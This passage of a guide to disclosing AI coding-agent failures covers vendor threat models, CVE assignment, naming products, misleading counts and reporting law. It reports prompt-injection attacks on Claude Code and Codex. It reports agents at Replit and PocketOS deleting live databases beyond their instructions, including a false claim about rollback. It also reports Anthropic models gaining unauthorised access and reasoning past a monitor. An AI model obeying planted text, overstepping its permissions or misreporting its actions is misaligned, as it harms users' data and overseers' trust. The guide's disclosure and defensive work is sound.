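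A vendor's threat model also affects what users learn about a flaw. One of the weaknesses in IDEsaster received CVE numbers for Cursor, Roo Code and Junie but none for GitHub Copilot or Kiro.dev, while Anthropic addressed it with a security warning. Counting CVE numbers would therefore have misled a customer comparing the products. A vendor that rejects a report may still fix the flaw. Anomaly, which makes OpenCode, told Pillar Security that malicious servers were outside its threat model, but patched the flaw at about the same time without an advisory or a CVE number.

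A vendor's triagers sometimes seem to disagree. Anthropic declined a report that Forever Security filed on 23 July about the browser in Claude Desktop, then accepted one that Noma Security filed the next day, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026). If the two reports described the same weakness, as the article implies, the result may have depended on who read each report or how it was worded. A finder whose report is declined therefore has good reason to appeal.

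Anthropic and Microsoft had both rejected Forever, citing the prompt that asks whether the user trusts a project. Forever's Gal Weizman replied that a coding agent is unusable in a project the user hasn't trusted, so everyone accepts the prompt and it gives them "zero protection". That is an exaggeration, because the prompt does protect the few who refuse. But a vendor shouldn't rely much on the prompt when nearly all its customers have to accept it.

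The best way to settle such disputes is to check what the vendor promised. GitHub responded to Plugin4Shell by saying that its own hosting service blocks the method. AIR's researchers pointed out that Copilot also accepts plugins hosted elsewhere, according to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*. Digital Matters found that GitHub's documentation describes a plugin tied to one version as immune to certain later changes at its source. If Copilot can still install different code, GitHub has broken a documented promise, whatever the threat model. Once another vendor has publicly fixed the same flaw, the finder can also cite that fix in an appeal.

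### What vendors share with each other

Software vendors have long shared some security information through trust groups and embargo lists, which give companies that depend on a component early notice of a flaw. These arrangements work well for a shared component such as PHP, because its maintainers know roughly who needs the fix. They are less useful for a design mistake that competitors made independently, since nobody has a list of the products that contain it.

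The AI developers have their own channel in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025 the forum announced that its members, by then including Amazon and Meta, had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern in advanced AI. All four vendors in the Plugin4Shell case are founding members, but the makers of Cursor, Windsurf and Augment were not among the founders. The agreement is also aimed at serious risks to public safety and national security, so it might not cover a missing check in a harness.

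The members exchange this information privately, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the three flaws went through the forum. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence of sharing. Sharing would not necessarily have helped with Plugin4Shell, because AIR told all four vendors directly in June and each still responded differently. It would help more with flaws that a finder has tested in only one product.

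### Describing products that are still unpatched

An account of a shared flaw has to cover products whose status differs, and readers will mostly look for the one they use. Vendors' own advisories are a useful model because they tell customers when a product is still under investigation. When PHP2Shell became public, Palo Alto Networks confirmed that all versions of two of its products were affected. Fortinet listed 12 products as under investigation and 12 as not affected, while Cisco was investigating 31 and had cleared none, according to Help Net Security's *What the PHP2Shell vulnerability means for Fortinet, Cisco and Palo Alto customers* (2026).

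Vague status labels can mislead readers. Wiz's summary table lists Augment and Windsurf as "In Progress", although Wiz wrote in the text that both companies had gone silent after acknowledging the report. The Hacker News used a better label in its table, "Acknowledged; no fix yet", and told users to keep the tools away from projects they don't trust. But it also wrote in the same article that the two vendors were working on fixes, which Wiz's timeline doesn't show. The finder should record what each vendor did and when, without guessing what it is doing now.

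For the three invented tools, the published table might look like this:

| Product and version | Status on 14 February 2027 | What users can do |
|---|---|---|
| Tool T 4.2 | Fixed in 4.3, retested on 13 February | Update to 4.3 |
| Tool U 2.0 | Still vulnerable on 13 February; the vendor acknowledged the report on 20 November and has given no date for a fix | Use it only on trusted projects, in a container |
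| Tool V 7.1 | Still vulnerable on 13 February; the vendor says the behaviour is intended | Turn on the setting that confines the agent to the project |
| Other tools | Not tested | Ask the vendor |

The last row matters because readers may otherwise take a missing product for a safe one. A retired product also needs its own row. Google advised Gemini CLI users to move to Antigravity, but every copy of Gemini CLI still installed remains vulnerable, as Help Net Security points out in *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched*. For those users, "No fix planned; stop using it for plugins" would be a more informative label than "deprecated". Old versions of patched tools are a problem too. Aonan Guan, whose team reported the GitHub flaws, told Lyons (2026), in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, that some users were still tied to a vulnerable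 version. The account should therefore give the oldest safe version of each product so readers can check their own.

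## Deciding whether to name the product

A finder can describe a failure without naming the tool, and sometimes should, but readers can't follow advice such as "update to version 4.3" unless they know which product it refers to. The choice depends mainly on whether an attacker could use the failure and how much testing supports the claim.

### Reasons for naming and objections to it

The main reason to name a product is so that its users can protect themselves. If a warning mentions only "a popular coding agent" that sometimes empties folders outside the project, the users of every agent have to wonder whether theirs is affected, and most will do nothing. If it names Tool T 4.2, that tool's users can make a backup or go back to version 4.1 the same day, and everyone else can ignore the warning.

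Naming the product also lets other people check the claim. Another user can run the same task in the same version, and the vendor can look for the session in its logs. Nobody can refute a claim about an unnamed tool, so a careless finder risks little by making one. Naming the product also gives the vendor a reason to act, because customers will ask about the failure.

The most serious objection is that naming a product gives attackers a target. This hardly matters for a pure accident, which an attacker can't use, but it matters a lot for an unfixed vulnerability, because even a rumour can prompt people to search for it with AI, as happened with the two PHP flaws in October. A finder should therefore normally keep the name of a vulnerable product private until there is a fix or the deadline passes.

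Results also go out of date quickly, whether or not they name the product, because vendors release new versions of coding tools every few days. A claim about an old version can stay in search results for years, and if the product isn't named, readers can't tell that the claim is out of date. It is better to name the product, put the version and test date in the first sentence, and add a note when the vendor fixes the problem.

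If a finder tests one tool and names it, readers may assume that its rivals are safer. The finder can address this by testing the rivals too, or at least by saying plainly that nobody has tested them.

The finder may want publicity or customers. Mindgard's post about Cursor also promoted its own security testing. A commercial motive doesn't make the reported run counts wrong, and anyone can check published transcripts. It is harder to check which products the finder chose to test and which results they left out, so a commercial motive can do the most damage by influencing those choices. Finders should state their interest and publish every result, including the uninteresting ones. They should also consider the contract and defamation risks before naming anyone.

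### What happened when researchers named companies

The closest evidence on whether naming works comes from facial analysis. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) followed up Gender Shades, an audit of how accurately commercial systems classified the gender of people in photographs. Gender Shades named IBM, Microsoft and Megvii (the maker of Face++), and compared their systems' error rates for men and women with darker and lighter skin, using a set of photographs called the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark.

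In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini retested the three companies' systems on the same benchmark, along with systems from Amazon and Kairos, which Gender Shades had not covered.

| Company | Overall error | Error for darker-skinned women |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, Microsoft and Megvii (named in the first audit) | Fell by 5.72 to 8.3 percentage points | Fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points |
| Amazon (not in the first audit) | 8.66% in August 2018 | 31.37% in August 2018 |
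| Kairos (not in the first audit) | 6.60% in August 2018 | 22.50% in August 2018 |

The three companies that Gender Shades named had all released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and the largest improvement was for darker-skinned women. The two companies it had not named performed significantly worse overall than those three.

Naming the companies probably helped, but the study can't prove that it caused the improvement, because it has no earlier measurements for Amazon and Kairos. If Amazon's system had been wrong about half of the darker-skinned women at the time of the first audit, Amazon would have improved by more than 18 points without being named. The three companies in the first audit also weren't chosen at random, and they might have improved the fastest anyway.

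Amazon and Kairos could also read the first audit, so they were not a clean comparison group. Besides getting bad publicity, the named companies learned which groups their systems failed on and what test the researchers would probably use again. A company could have improved its score by concentrating on photographs like those in the benchmark. A private report with the same information might have led to some of the same improvement. To separate the effect of publicity from that of the information, a study would have to name some vendors at random and write privately to the others.

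Raji and Buolamwini provide firmer evidence for the objection about untested rivals. A customer who read the first audit and switched from one of the three named companies to Amazon would have ended up with a worse system. In August 2018, Amazon's system was wrong about nearly a third of darker-skinned women, a higher error rate than any of the three named companies had by then.

### Replit's deleted database

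In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was building an application with Replit's coding agent and describing his progress on X. Although he had told the agent to make no further changes, it deleted his live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then reported that he could not restore the data by rolling back to an earlier state, but Lemkin tried the rollback and it worked.

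Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied publicly within days. He called the deletion unacceptable and offered Lemkin a refund. Replit began automatically separating each project's development database from its live one, and said it was working on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without letting it change code.

Separating the databases was a good repair because it removed the condition that led to the damage when Wang and colleagues recreated the incident. Replit may already have been planning the change, but the speed of its response suggests that Lemkin's posts at least made it happen sooner. Lemkin also had a large audience, and an ordinary customer who posted the same complaint might have waited much longer for the chief executive to answer.

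It was clear which product to name because Replit supplied the agent, the workspace and the database. Deciding when to post was harder, because Lemkin was posting as events unfolded and his first account of the damage relied on the agent's false statement about the rollback. Someone who has just lost data should try to recover it before saying publicly that it is gone.

### PocketOS and the question of whom to name

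On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. The agent ran in the Cursor editor and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and Railway hosted the database. The AI Incident Database lists the case as incident 1469.

The agent was working on a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It found a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway. It used an access token from a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it could also delete live data. Railway's interface carried out the command without asking for confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the recent backups, because Railway kept them in the same volume.

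PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, named all three companies the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that Crane's account drew 4.5 million views and that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, helped restore the data within an hour of joining the public discussion. Railway also patched its safeguards, according to the AI Incident Database.

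Railway responded most visibly, but the headlines tended to leave it out. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) named Claude and Cursor in its headline, but not Railway. The incident database's title does the same. Any program with that token could have deleted the volume, whether or not it used AI, so Railway customers with similar tokens needed the warning at least as much as Cursor users did.

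PocketOS also had some responsibility. The Freedom of the Press Foundation attributes the loss partly to a decision to give an AI agent access to production code. That is a little unfair if, as Crane says, the company didn't know what the token allowed. But PocketOS did leave the token in a file the agent could read.

The evidence against the model is the weakest. Claude chose a reckless repair once, but a single event can't show that another model would have done better in the same project. Much of the explanation also came from the agent's "confession", which is weak evidence of why it acted. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* warned readers to treat the details with caution for this reason.

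In a case like this, the finder should name every company that the evidence shows played a part, and describe what each did. For example, the finder could write, "Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's live database through Railway, which did not ask for confirmation and kept the backups in the same volume." The sentence is long, but it lets each company's customers see what concerns them. If a headline has room for only one name, it should name the product whose users most urgently need to change something.

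### AI Now's demonstration

Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov of the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies AI policy, named Claude Code and Codex in a report published on 8 July 2026. They showed that text planted in an open-source project could make either agent run an attacker's program when a user asked it to check the project for security flaws. The attack worked in the modes that let the agent run commands it classifies as safe without the user's approval.

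Their claim is a good model of how to specify what was tested. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* lists the exact versions they tested on Linux: four of Claude Code, from 2.1.116 to 2.1.199, and one of Codex, 0.142.4. It also lists the models used, which were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 5 and Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.5 in Codex. Readers can tell from this that the weakness lasted through many releases of Claude Code, and that the test doesn't show whether the same is true of Codex.

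It is less clear whether Khlaaf and Milanov told the vendors before publication. They said that their findings were outside both companies' security disclosure policies, but that they had contacted both and offered to help verify the results. Infosecurity Magazine gives no date for that contact. OpenAI had run a bounty for some kinds of prompt injection since March, so there was at least one channel worth trying. Even if a finding is out of scope, the vendor can still correct a mistake or warn its customers. A published claim should include the date the finder told each vendor.

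The AI Now Institute concluded that agentic AI is not fit for purpose in safety-critical and national security work, and that existing mitigations will fail against this attack. Tests of two vendors' products can't support this broad conclusion by themselves. The institute also argues that models cannot reliably distinguish untrusted data from instructions, so other agents should have the same weakness. That is plausible, since prompt injection has worked on many other coding agents, but it is an inference about products the researchers didn't test.

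Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI agreed that further training wouldn't remove the weakness, but rejected the broader conclusion. He said the danger comes from a common but poor setup in which one agent reads untrusted material, runs commands and can reach sensitive systems, with only a safety classifier as protection. AI Now Institute makes a narrower recommendation, close to his view, that agents able to run arbitrary code or reach critical systems shouldn't read untrusted data. This recommendation is much better supported, and users of Claude Code and Codex could follow it straight away without knowing how the attack worked.

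### How counts can mislead

Researchers at Georgia Tech run a project that looks for vulnerabilities that AI coding tools introduced into published software. These flaws are in programs that people wrote with the tools, not in the tools themselves. In March 2026 the project identified 35 such CVEs. The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* lists 27 for Claude Code, four for GitHub Copilot, two for Devin, and one each for Aether and Cursor.

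Vibe Security Radar's counts don't show that Claude Code writes the most dangerous code, because the project can only count flaws from tools that leave a signature in their changes, such as an email address or a line naming the tool as co-author. According to the project, it starts from the change that fixed a vulnerability, traces the faulty lines back to the change that introduced them, and looks there for a signature. An AI model then judges whether that change caused the flaw.

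Claude Code normally signs its work. Hanqing Zhao, who founded the project, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* that Claude Code "always leaves a signature", whereas Copilot's inline suggestions leave no trace. If two tools each introduced 100 vulnerabilities, but one signed all its changes and the other signed a tenth of them, the project would find 100 from the first tool and about 10 from the second.

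Signatures can also disappear later. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that a squash merge, which combines several changes into one, erases this information. Some authors remove it themselves. Zhao gives the example of OpenClaw, a project that relied heavily on AI and has more than 300 security advisories. His team could confirm AI involvement in only about 20 of them. He estimates that the true number of AI-introduced vulnerabilities across open-source software is five to ten times what his team detects.

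The number of flaws traced to a tool also depends on how much people use it. By March, Claude Code accounted for more than 4% of public changes on GitHub, and a tool that writes more code can introduce more flaws in total even if it introduces fewer per change. A fair comparison would divide each tool's flaws by the amount of code it wrote, but that amount is also hard to find. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) used several detection methods together and counted 850,157 changes by Claude Code and 1,127,201 by Copilot's agent in one snapshot of public projects. Most of Claude Code's changes carry a signature in the message and don't come from a dedicated bot account, so a search for bot accounts alone would have missed most of them. The same study found that people reverted Claude Code's changes less often than human-written ones, which gives a very different impression of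 the tool than a count of its flaws.

The totals also change quickly and are easy to mix up. The project had found 74 CVEs by 20 March, and Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* showed 78 four days later. The 27 attributed to Claude Code are out of March's 35, so "27 of 74" would mix one month's count with a total for more than ten months. Kapernikov, a software company, gives overall totals of 49 for Claude Code and 15 for Copilot, and warns that these don't reflect the real distribution of risk either. Zhao told The Register that the 74 were a lower bound and not a ratio. He also said that the low total didn't show that AI writes safer code than people do.

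Publishing such a ranking without explanation could give vendors a reason to stop labeling their AI's work, because a vendor that labels it looks worse than one that doesn't. Without the labels, it would be harder for everyone to trace flaws. The finder can avoid this by writing "27 of the 35 flaws with a detectable AI signature" and explaining the imbalance in the same paragraph.

Raw counts from automated scans can overstate a product's flaws. The security company Theori scanned 28 applications built by AI agents and got 8,827 detections. After it removed duplicates and kept only the flaws it could confirm with working exploits, 434 were left, according to Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app* (2026). Publishing the raw figure next to a product's name would have overstated the confirmed flaws about twentyfold.

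Small comparisons can also look more decisive than they are. DryRun Security asked Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini to build the same two applications, then scanned the results. One application was a game, and a scan before the work began had found no issues in it. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* (2026) reports that the final versions of the game had eight issues from Claude, seven from Gemini and six from Codex. If Claude and Codex were equally prone to security issues, so that each of their 14 issues was as likely to come from one as from the other, their counts would still differ by at least two 79% of the time.

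The ranking also depended on what DryRun counted. In the same game, Claude had the most issues at the end, but Gemini had introduced the most along the way and finished with the most serious ones. DryRun sells automated code review and used its own product to count the issues. Its more useful result was that all three agents made many of the same mistakes, such as leaving access controls incomplete, because users of any of the three can act on that without deciding which is best.

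### Options between silence and immediate naming

A finder doesn't have to choose between naming the product today and never naming it.

| Option | What users can do | Main drawback | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the product anonymous | Take general precautions | Nobody can check the claim | The weakness affects nearly every tool, or the account is about a test method |
| Name it after a fix | Install the update | Users get no warning while they wait | A vulnerability, provided there is also a deadline |
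| Announce the vendor, product and dates early | Watch for an update | Attackers learn where to look | Other companies have to ship the fix too |
| Name it once the vendor has had a chance to reply | Take precautions at once | The vendor may not have a fix | An accident that no attacker could use |

Leaving the product unnamed protects the vendor from unfair blame if the evidence is weak, but a finder with weak evidence would usually do better to run more tests. Readers may still identify the product from a detail about the interface or the date of a fix, because there are few popular coding agents. If they guess wrongly, they will blame a company that had nothing to do with the failure.

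*Naming after a fix* suits most vulnerabilities because users learn which product is affected when they can do something about it. If finders always waited for a fix, though, a vendor that never fixed the flaw would never have to explain it to customers. The finder therefore needs to set a date after which they will name the product even without a fix.

*Early notice* is Project Zero's approach. Since July 2025 the team has announced each report within about a week, naming the vendor and product and giving the dates of the report and its deadline. Willis explained that the main purpose was to alert companies that build a supplier's software into their own products, so that they could ask for the fix and pass it on sooner. He also expected the notices to help the public track how long a fix takes to reach users' devices. The team withholds technical details that it believes would help someone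 find the flaw.

In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, Schneier (2025) liked the extra pressure on vendors but worried that a notice with no indication of severity could cause unnecessary panic. He pointed out that Google isn't neutral, because it benefits when people lose confidence in its competitors' products. A reader replied that half of the flaws then listed under the policy were in Google's own products.

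The list that Google Project Zero updated on 3 November 2026 partly eases the worry about neutrality, because five of the six unfixed reports past their deadline concerned Android or Google's Pixel phones. But it also shows why Schneier wanted more context. Of the 44 open reports still within their deadline, 33 were about Apple products, and 30 of those concerned software that handles images. The team had evidently been looking hard at Apple's image software, and the list doesn't give the severity of the bugs, so it can't show whether Apple's products are less secure than anyone else's.

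Early notice is probably a poor choice for most coding tools. It would make sense for a flaw in VS Code that Cursor and Windsurf also had to fix, because the makers of those two products could prepare. If only one vendor can fix the flaw, the notice mainly worries users and prompts attackers to look for it. Willis accepted that vendors in this position might get unwelcome attention, but they were a minority of those his team dealt with. The notice may also break the terms of a bounty such as Anthropic's.

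### An unfair claim and a fair one

In the invented Tool T case, files outside the project disappeared in 15 of 20 runs. A finder could turn that result into this:

> Tool T wipes your files 75% of the time. It is the most dangerous coding agent you can buy, and the company knew.

The percentage is arithmetically correct, but the finder ran only one task, and chose it because it had already gone wrong. Suppose one session in 75,000 involves a similar task, and the agent fails in three-quarters of those. Then the agent loses files in one session in 100,000. The failure is still worth fixing, but the rate is far below 75%. The finder also omits the version, ranks the tool against competitors they never tested, and makes an accusation about what the company knows without any evidence for it.

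After the vendor releases a fix, a fair version might read:

> **Tool T 4.2 can empty a folder outside the project without asking, so I recommend updating to 4.3.** A user lost a week's work when the tool emptied a folder beside a project. In November 2026 I tested version 4.2 with Model M 3.1 on Linux, using default settings and invented files. I repeated the user's task, clearing old build files, 20 times, and files outside the project disappeared in 15 runs (exact 95% interval 51–91%). According to the documentation, the tool should have asked first. No outside files disappeared in 20 runs of version 4.1, or in 20 runs of 4.2 with the build folder inside the project. With another model in the same tool, the failure occurred in 13 of 20 runs. I chose this task because it had failed before, so these figures do not show how often the failure happens in ordinary use. I have not tested other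 tools. I told the vendor on 16 November, and it has confirmed the fault and released version 4.3. I saw no failures in 20 runs of 4.3, but the failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, so I also recommend keeping backups. I have no financial interest in Tool T or its competitors.

The headline matters most, because many people will read nothing else. This one names the version, uses "can" and includes advice for users. It doesn't name Model M, because the tests pointed to the harness as the cause. A headline blaming Model M would lead users to switch models but keep using the same faulty tool.

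If the vendor disputes the result, the account should include the vendor's reason and any test that bears on it. For example, if the vendor replies that the user had turned off approvals, the finder could point to the runs with default settings so that readers can judge the dispute.

To compare Tool T with its rivals, the finder should run the same task in the current version of each tool, the same number of times and in the same week, and publish every result. Default settings are best for the comparison because most people use them, but the finder should say where the defaults differ. The finder shouldn't rank tools on small differences. If two tools both had a true failure rate of about 68%, their failure counts in 20 runs each would differ by three or more roughly 40% of the time. Counts of 15 and 12 failures would therefore justify warning the users of both tools, but not telling anyone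 to switch.

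## Publishing the account and notifying databases and authorities

Most readers of the finder's public account will want to know within a minute whether the failure affects them. The vendor, other researchers and journalists will check the details, and database maintainers will copy from the account, so one mistake can end up in several places.

### The parts of the account

The account should open with the affected versions and what users should do now, because many readers will stop there. It should list separately the versions that failed, those that passed the same test, and those nobody has tested. For example, version 4.2 of the invented Tool T failed, while 4.1 and 4.3 showed no failures in 20 runs each. Older versions, Windows and macOS are untested. Writing "all versions up to 4.2" would be wrong and would needlessly worry users of 4.1.

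The advice should include a workaround for people who can't update. Tool T's users could go back to 4.1 or move the build folder inside the project, and the finder has tested both. Some users may have lost files without noticing, so the advice should also tell them which folders to check, and to check soon, before their backup software replaces the last good copy.

The account then describes what happened, keeping the evidence separate from the explanation. The transcripts show that Tool T did not ask for approval. The explanation, that a change in version 4.2 broke the approval check, is only likely until the vendor confirms it.

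The rest of the account helps readers judge the finder as well as the tool. For Tool T, it might read:

> I emailed the vendor's security address on 16 November 2026, and an engineer acknowledged the report on 18 November. On 30 November I published a general warning about backups. The vendor confirmed on 9 December that version 4.2 had stopped asking for approval, and it released 4.3 on 14 December. It read a draft of this account on 11 December and corrected one version number. It disputes nothing else. The user who lost the work is a colleague. I have accepted no payment from the vendor or its competitors. I am withholding the test project and one setting until 13 January 2027 so that people have time to install 4.3. I have permanently removed my colleague's file names.

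If the vendor disagrees with the account, the finder should publish the vendor's reply in full if it is short, so that nobody can complain of selective quotation. Some bounty terms cover correspondence, so the finder should check them before publishing the reply. The finder should also declare any reward from the vendor as an interest, because a payment could make the finder too gentle on the vendor.

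### How much technical detail to publish

For each detail, the finder can ask whether users need it to protect themselves and whether it would help an attacker. The table covers failures that an attacker could exploit.

| Detail | Before a fix | After a fix |
|---|---|---|
| Product, version, effect and workaround | Publish when a warning is due | Publish |
| The ordinary request that leads to the failure | Publish only if users need it to avoid the failure | Publish |
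| What an attacker would have to control | Describe generally, such as "a project from a stranger" | Publish |
| The exact trigger and the test project | Hold back | Publish once users have had time to update |
| Passwords, personal data and an employer's code | Never publish | Never publish |

If no attacker could use the failure, the finder can publish everything except the last row immediately. If the vendor has missed the deadline, the finder should still try a warning that leaves out the trigger before publishing everything.

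If the finder never releases the test project, other researchers can't check the result. Before releasing the project, the finder can publish its checksum. Readers can then recompute the checksum from the released project and confirm that the finder hasn't changed anything since publishing it.

### Where to lodge a record

An account on a personal website may vanish, and few people will come across it. A database entry is easier to find and puts the failure beside similar ones. The table covers the CVE catalogue, the AI Incident Database, the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) and the incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. Its information on what the last three accept comes from the survey by Longpre and colleagues.

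| Place | What it accepts | Company names and disputed claims | Tool T's lost folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE catalogue | Security vulnerabilities | Every record names a product, and anyone can dispute it | Fits only if the missing prompt is a security flaw |
| AI Incident Database | Incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities | Names companies but labels their roles as alleged | Fits |
| AVID | Vulnerabilities and hazards | Names the system's developer and deployer | The failure fits as a hazard, but the loss is an incident |
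| OECD monitor | Incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities | Mostly repeats names from news reports | Fits, but may never appear without press coverage |

A deletion with no attacker fits the AI Incident Database better than the CVE catalogue, which requires an exploitable weakness. The database covers alleged harms and near harms in which an AI system played a part. A lost folder is harm to property, so the finder doesn't need to show that anyone could have caused it on purpose.

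A CVE number is still possible for Tool T, particularly if tests show that someone who edits the project's settings can choose the folder. Under CVE Program rules that took effect on 25 August 2026, an organisation that assigns numbers must not base its decision solely on the technology being AI. If it can't reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort, it should lean towards assigning a number.

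NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that failures such as adversarial prompts look like vulnerabilities but don't fit the CVE definition. NVIDIA supplies AI models, so it has an interest in keeping them out of the CVE catalogue. Even on NVIDIA's view, a fault in Tool T's harness would be in the kind of software that CVEs are meant to cover.

The new rules also require a vendor that assigns its own CVE numbers to offer a way to request one without accepting confidentiality or other terms that would prevent publication of the record. If it doesn't, it loses its right to the first decision, and the finder can go to another organisation. The rules don't release finders from terms they have already accepted.

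If a vulnerability is already public, the vendor has 72 hours to respond to a request for a number. If the vendor refuses or does not respond, a supervising organisation in the programme must decide whether the vulnerability exists. If it does, that organisation must have someone else assign the number within 72 hours of learning of the refusal.

A CVE record can't be the first public disclosure of a vulnerability. It needs a separate public reference, preferably one that people can read without logging in, and the finder's published account can be that reference. If the vendor disputes the record, the organisation responsible for it can mark it as disputed but must explain why. If there turns out to be no vulnerability, the organisation can withdraw the record.

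The incident databases cover a wider range of claims, many of them untested. Labelling a company's role as "alleged" warns readers, but it doesn't protect a person who submits a false accusation. The finder should submit only claims that the account supports, then check the finished entry, including its title. The title may leave out a company, as it does in the PocketOS entry.

### Reports that the law requires

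The laws below require companies, not independent finders, to report incidents. But a company may learn of an incident from a finder's email, and that can start its time limit for reporting.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Time limit | Does Tool T's failure qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days from discovery | No |
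| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | Almost certainly not |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, since 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers of software and connected devices | Vulnerabilities under active attack, and severe security incidents | First warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 | Probably not |
| EU AI Act, Article 73, in practice from 2 December 2027 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | Usually 15 days | Not for an ordinary coding tool |

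The finder's 20 runs used invented files in a container, so they harmed nobody and trigger none of these duties. Only the user's original loss of a week's work might trigger them.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets a very high threshold for reporting. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so a company that only builds a harness around someone else's model may have no duty to report. Three of its four kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or the harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. If a week's work is worth $3,000, more than 333,000 users would have to lose a week's work in the same incident for the damage to exceed $1 billion. The model must also have acted in one of the ways the law lists, such as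 escaping its user's control.

The fourth kind is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such deception. An agent that tells a *user* the tests passed when it never ran them doesn't meet that definition.

A developer that discovers a critical safety incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. A large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million.

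Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents, and the California Department of Technology directs them to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center to do so. A report must include the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The state must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. Reporting to California is no substitute for a public account, because the reports are exempt from public-records requests and the state's yearly summary, due from 2027, will be anonymous.

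For someone reporting an ordinary failure, the useful part of SB 53 is its requirement that frontier developers publish a way for people to contact them whenever they release a new model.

New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It also covers critical safety incidents, so a lost folder is very unlikely to qualify. The main difference for developers is the shorter deadline.

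The EU Cyber Resilience Act is more relevant to coding tools because it covers ordinary software sold in the EU, regardless of the model's size. It requires vendors to report a vulnerability when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it. That duty doesn't apply here because the finder has only an untested suspicion that someone could choose which folder Tool T empties. A finder who has evidence of an attack should put it in the first line of the report, since the vendor must report the attack within 24 hours of becoming aware of it.

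The duty to report severe incidents is harder to rule out. It covers incidents that affect a product's ability to protect the availability of important data, and the wording doesn't require an attacker. The law is probably not meant to cover one user's accidental data loss, but a vendor that learned of hundreds of them should take legal advice. Anyone can also voluntarily report a vulnerability or incident to the designated national response team or the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA.

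Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents, including serious harm to property, but only for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure. A general coding agent is not normally high-risk. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Longpre and colleagues did not design FLARE-AI to format reports for regulators, so it can't be used to satisfy Article 73.

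European data-protection law can treat the accidental loss of personal data as a breach. A company whose coding agent deletes a customer database may therefore have to notify its regulator, even if the tool's vendor has no duty to report anything.

### Anthropic's account of its own incidents

Because the legal thresholds are so high, most agent failures become public only if somebody chooses to publish them, and developers often don't. According to CalMatters (2025), a Stanford group found that only three of the 13 AI companies it studied regularly produced incident reports.

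On 9 September 2026, Anthropic published a long assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were doing security exercises that an outside partner had built. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

The assessment disclosed much that reflected badly on Anthropic. The company judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and explained away evidence that the systems were real. It said it had been a mistake to remove some safety training from Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious case. It also found that one of its monitoring systems would probably have missed that case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated.

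Anthropic also tested whether the automatic check in Claude Code's auto mode would have stopped the models. In the three incidents it studied closely, the check would have denied 66%, 55% and 7% of the model's actions. Anthropic concluded that the check would have caught two of the three incidents. Users of auto mode can learn more from these figures than from a general assurance that safeguards exist.

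Anthropic did not name the affected organisations and published the transcript of only one incident. In July it had explained that it was withholding the other transcripts to protect those organisations. It had not yet studied the fourth incident in the same depth. It also left out a separate case reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains.

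Outsiders can read the published transcript and compare it with Anthropic's description, but they can't check the search behind its claim that there were no other incidents of similar or worse severity. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. Outsiders also can't check most of the company's judgements about why the models acted as they did. Anthropic relied heavily on AI graders and acknowledged that people could not verify all of the graders' decisions.

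METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, is in a much better position because Anthropic agreed to give it wide access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information, for an initial eight weeks. The outside review was useful even before it began. While collecting material for METR, Anthropic noticed that its first search had missed some transcripts, and this led it to the fourth incident.

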